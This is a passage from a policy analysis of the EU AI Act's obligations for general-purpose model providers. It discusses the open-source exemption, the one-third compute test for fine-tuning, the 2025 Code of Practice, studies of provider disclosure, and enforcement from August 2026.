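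A company places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying it for free can still be commercial, so a company that gives away a model to attract customers has to comply. A university that trains a model for research and posts it online may not have to. Bloom, a large language model released in 2022, falls between these two cases. Hundreds of researchers worked on it as an open science project, but as Gorwa and Veale note, Hugging Face, a company with investors, played an important part in organising it.

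Suppose a recruitment firm downloads the university's model and builds a CV sorter on it. The firm did not develop the model, so the rule in Recital 97 about a company's own models does not apply. The firm must meet the high-risk requirements for the CV sorter, but possibly nobody has to publish a summary of the model's training data or adopt a copyright policy. A company could exploit this by paying a non-profit to train and release a model that the company then uses, although a regulator might well treat that as commercial activity.

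There is a reasonable case for the limit, since few university departments have staff who could handle Annex XI and the legislators did not want the Act to hold back research. But the exclusion depends on the circumstances of a model's release, and once thousands of companies have built on the model, its training data matters just as much as if a company had sold it.

### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation duties towards regulators and downstream providers. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page, the licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution". The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), and information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, as *Studying AI Act Mentions*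 (2026) explains, and models with systemic risk get no exemption.

A company can use an open model's weights to run and test it, but not to find out where the training data came from or how the developer filtered it. The rationale for the exemption, that anyone can examine an open model, is therefore only partly true. The maker of a CV sorter may receive less information about an open model than about a closed one, because the closed model's provider must at least supply what Annex XII lists.

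Gorwa and Veale observed in the marketplaces article that many supposedly open models lack true open-source licences, and that developers increasingly attach conditions on use to prevent abuse. A developer who forbids harmful uses might lose the open-source exemption because the licence no longer allows every use. The Commission's guidelines leave some room for proportionate safety restrictions, but not for licences limited to research or non-commercial use. A developer who limits a model to research out of caution may therefore face more paperwork than one who allows all uses, provided that the release counts as commercial.

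### Fine-tuning by successive companies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. MLex's *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* pointed out that, under the Act's preamble, a company that fine-tunes a model also has duties, but only for its own changes. European companies had heard throughout the negotiations that the chapter would apply only to model makers such as OpenAI and Mistral.

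The guidelines of July 2025 largely removed this concern. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only under certain conditions. The main indication is that the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original, as a diagram in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) shows. Most companies that adapt a model use far less.

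The test applies to each modification separately. Suppose an original model was trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold. One third of that is 3×10^24. Three unrelated companies, A, B and C, then modify the model in turn, each using 2×10^24 FLOP and starting from the version the previous company released. All figures in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the systemic-risk threshold is 10.

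| Company | Computation added | More than one third of the original? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 9 | Not applicable | 9 |
| A | 2 | No | 11 |
| B | 2 | No | 13 |
| C | 2 | No | 15 |

None of the three companies becomes a provider. This holds even if B and C compare their work with the version they received instead of the first one, which raises their limits to about 3.7 and 4.3. Yet the total computation passes the systemic-risk threshold as soon as A has finished, and the three companies together add two thirds of the original computation. The original developer never trained a model above the threshold, and under the one-third test none of the three companies has to notify the Commission or carry out the Article 55 tests.

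The result would be different if the original developer had done all the work. If the developer, or someone acting on its behalf, continues work after the first large training run, the guidelines count all of that work as part of the same model. The developer would cross the threshold at 1.1×10^25 FLOP and would have to comply. Hiring A, B and C as contractors would not change this, so the gap exists only where the companies really are independent.

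The one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could try to argue that C's does. But C contributed only 13% of the total computation, and could fairly say that it had relied on the Commission's own figure.

A company faces a much stricter test if it cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took. According to Freshfields, it then compares the computation used for its own modification with one third of the general thresholds. For a model without systemic risk, that means one third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. A's modification is 60 times larger, so A would become a provider after all. Whether A has duties could therefore depend on whether the original developer disclosed a number that Annex XII does not require it to share.

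Few companies would use 2×10^24 FLOP to adapt a model, so this exact chain may be rare. Small modifications with large effects are a more common problem. In a Bluesky post of 12 November 2025 about a British plan to test AI models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, Veale wrote that abusers do not use "vanilla models". They add LoRAs, which are small sets of extra weights, to make the images realistic. Veale concluded that testing the original models would not achieve much. The post was not about the AI Act, but it also gives a reason to doubt the one-third test, because training a LoRA can change what a model does with a tiny fraction of the original computation.

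The alternative of treating everyone who fine-tunes a model as a provider would burden thousands of small firms whose changes are harmless. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose "federated compliance" for modified models. If that means dividing the duties among the companies in the chain, each would need to know what the others had done to the model. Annex XII and the open-source exemption leave out that kind of information.

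## Codes of practice as a way to show compliance

Article 53 requires a model provider to give its customers enough information and to have a copyright policy, but it does not specify how much information is enough or exactly what the policy must contain. A provider can look for these details in a code of practice, a voluntary document drawn up under the procedure in Article 56. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy wanted codes instead of binding duties. The final Act made the duties binding, and following a code is one way for a provider to show that it meets them.

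### From draft to signature

Under the 2024 text of Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps others to draw up a code of practice. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society groups, industry, academics, downstream providers and independent experts may support the work. The code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for it.

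The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the code covers those duties adequately. The Commission may also approve the code through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, which gives it "general validity" in the EU. The Act does not specify what this would mean for a company that has not signed. The AI Office may invite all providers to sign but cannot require them to. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

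Article 53(4) of the EU AI Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show compliance only "until a harmonised standard is published" (EU AI Act, *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*).

| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | Experts and other participants, with the AI Office's help |
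| Official check | The Commission publishes a reference in the Official Journal | The AI Office and AI Board assess it, and the Commission may approve it |
| Benefit to a provider that follows it | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | A way to demonstrate compliance |

A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law. If it follows a code of practice instead, it can offer that as evidence of compliance, and the Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission also assesses.

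Signing the code still has advantages. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, but not a presumption of conformity. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when setting a fine.

The Commission also offered signatories a year of leniency. Until August 2026, the AI Office would treat a signatory that fell short as acting in good faith and help it comply. Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry said in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI guide ‘leaves key questions unresolved’* that this could create a "two-tier system", in which companies that did not sign faced immediate legal risk. The difference was probably smaller than they suggested, since the Commission had no power to fine any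 model provider before August 2026.

### Rule-making by appointed experts

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that private standards bodies would do the real rule-making, with little public input and no veto for Parliament. The first Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 and which anyone can read for free, avoids some of these problems. The Commission chose the independent experts who drafted it, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that more than 1,400 stakeholders from industry, academia, civil society and rightsholders took part, while other accounts give about 1,000. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version, according to Freshfields' *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

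The number of participants is a poor guide to who had influence. Small charities, unlike large companies, usually cannot pay staff to answer three drafts in a few months. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, citing Veale and Quintais, describes the experts involved as mostly self-nominated, which may have favoured people whose employers gave them the time. Parliament has no veto over the Code.

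The constitutional objection to delegating rule-making is weaker for the Code, because the Code creates no presumption of conformity and the Commission itself judges each provider's compliance. The objection would be stronger if companies came to treat the Code as compulsory. The William Fry lawyers thought this was already happening with the copyright chapter, which they called the clearest example of a shift towards a "quasi-regulatory framework".

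### What the Code contains and who signed it

The Code's transparency chapter, one of three, contains a Model Documentation Form, which lists the facts a provider must record about its model. The form indicates whether each entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. A national authority that wants information must ask through the AI Office, state its legal basis and purpose, and request only what it strictly needs.

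Under the copyright chapter, signatories may collect only content they can lawfully access, without circumventing technical protections. They must exclude websites on a list that EU authorities will maintain. Their crawlers (programs that collect web pages) must obey robots.txt files, which list the pages crawlers should skip, and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories also need a contact point and a complaints process for rightsholders.

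In the same chapter, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms, although Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that this second commitment does not bind open-source providers.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider must assess a default list of risks, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offences and harmful manipulation. It then compares each risk with acceptance criteria it has set in advance, and must reduce any risk that fails them. Because each provider chooses its own criteria, two signatories could judge the same risk differently. The chapter also provides for outside evaluators,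 which Verfassungsblog calls controversial.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, name Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Article 56(7) appears to allow a partial signature mainly in the opposite case, where a provider without systemic-risk models limits itself to the basic duties.

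### Veale and Quintais on the risk of relying on the Code

*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, by Veale and Quintais, is dated 17 November 2025, four months after the Code appeared. It finds "significant omissions and misstatements" in the Code and warns that some may create a compliance risk for a company that relies on it. The paper also finds contradictions between the Act and guideline documents such as the Code, and between the Act and other areas of law. It pays particular attention to copyright.

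A code of practice is meant to show compliance with the Act, but it cannot change what the Act requires. If the Code's commitments fall short of Article 53, a signatory can keep all of them and still break the law. Two hypothetical cases, which are not taken from Veale and Quintais, show how this might happen.

The first concerns copyright opt-outs. EU law generally lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving the right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats as unsettled what counts as a machine-readable reservation beyond robots.txt. The Commission later consulted on which opt-out protocols are state of the art, technically workable and widely adopted, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

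Suppose a news site puts its opt-out in each article's metadata, in a format few publishers use. A signatory's crawler checks robots.txt and the common formats, misses this one and copies the articles. If a court later held that the opt-out was valid, the signatory might have had an inadequate policy under the Act despite following the Code.

The signatory could also face a copyright claim, since following the Code creates no presumption that it has complied with copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. A provider with proportionate safeguards may still lose such a case if its model reproduces the lyrics.

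Stricter opt-out rules would also have drawbacks. Bruegel, an economic think tank, criticised the March 2025 draft as "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". It agreed that developers should not train on pirated content, but objected to requiring them to follow rightsholders' machine-readable protocols, which come in many kinds. Developers would struggle to follow every format a publisher might invent, so a limit like the one in the Code is reasonable. However, a court might not accept the same limit.

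The second case concerns information for downstream providers. Article 53(1)(b) requires documents that contain "at a minimum" the items in Annex XII and that enable the customer to understand the model and meet its own duties under the Act. A signatory that fills in the parts of the form meant for customers would probably meet the first requirement. It might not meet the second if the customer makes a CV sorter and needs details of bias testing that Annex XII leaves out. The signatory could invoke trade secrets, and the Act does not say how to balance these against the customer's need for information.

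*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* cites Veale and Quintais's conclusion that the limits on downstream information largely persist under the Code. The Act leaves part of the problem to contracts: Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The AI Office may recommend model terms but has not yet published any. Without them, a small software firm is unlikely to get more information or access than a large model developer wants to give.

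In practice, a signatory that follows the Code carefully runs a fairly small risk of a fine. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU* (2024), and it has already found the Code adequate. It can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and a company that followed an officially assessed code could argue that any breach was neither. But the Commission's opinion does not bind the EU courts, and a judgment on opt-outs could immediately make the Code out of date.

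A commentator on Verfassungsblog took a more favourable view and called the Code "a promising step forward". Companies were then asking the EU to suspend enforcement for two years. The commentator argued that the Code could clarify vague duties and serve as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it. This is compatible with Veale and Quintais's findings, since a code can be useful on most points and wrong on a few. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* was more critical of the transparency chapter. It argued that the drafters had missed chances to use existing research on meaningful transparency, and warned of "a false sense of security".

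### What providers disclose in practice

If the Code made companies more open, signatories should document their models better than others do. Dalerci and colleagues compared 39 language models from 13 providers as part of a benchmark for the German public sector. They asked 21 questions about each model, 20 based on the Code and one on whether the provider had signed it. Two team members looked for answers on the provider's website, in model cards (the description pages published with models) and in technical papers. They scored each answer from zero to two points, for a maximum of 42.

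The 18 models from signatories of the Code scored 27.6 on average, and the other 21 scored 26.3. But one question gave signatories two points for signing the Code. Without it, their average is 25.6, slightly below that of the other models. The results also vary by subject.

| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
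| Computation and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Dalerci and colleagues suggest that commercial providers publish rules on use because they need them to govern their customers, while the other group contains more open models, whose release involves more documentation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of signing. All 18 signatory models come from four companies, and several, such as GPT-4o, are older than the Code. The study also counted only public information, whereas the Code mostly concerns documents that providers give to authorities and customers, so a signatory could score badly and still keep all its commitments.

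*Studying AI Act Mentions* looked at a much larger group of developers. The researchers collected about 4.2 million Hugging Face pages describing models, datasets and applications created up to 2 September 2026. They searched these for references to the Act, and two people classified the matches by hand. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

Of the 1,012 model pages among them, 955 contained statements about compliance or responsibility. Many were a sentence or two long, and they tended to state who was responsible without explaining how anyone had complied. One developer had mistaken the 10^23 FLOP figure in the Commission's guidelines for a threshold in the Act. The researchers also found 41 discussions that mentioned the Act. Fifteen of these alleged violations, but a single user had started ten of the fifteen.

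These figures do not measure how many developers break the law. Many of the projects are probably small or non-commercial and have no duties under Article 53, and a developer can document a model properly without naming the Act. There was some sign that the law affects behaviour. In one discussion, the owners of the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired them partly to prepare for the Act's requirements.

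Researchers in the recruitment study examined the problem from the customer's side. They worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical CV-screening tool that uses another company's language model without fine-tuning it. They turned the Act's high-risk requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the tool's maker can see how the whole system computes a candidate's score, including the parts that run on the other company's model.

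With a closed model, the maker can keep a record of its prompts, or remove parts of a CV and see how the score changes. An open model also lets it examine the model's internal workings. The study identifies where information is likely to be missing, but does not test the checklist on real products or measure how often the gaps occur.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to supervise model providers and enforce their duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office can now demand the documentation that outside researchers could not see. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a provider to comply, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

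Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code cannot be fined for that alone, but it loses its evidence of compliance and must show in another way that it has met the Act's requirements.
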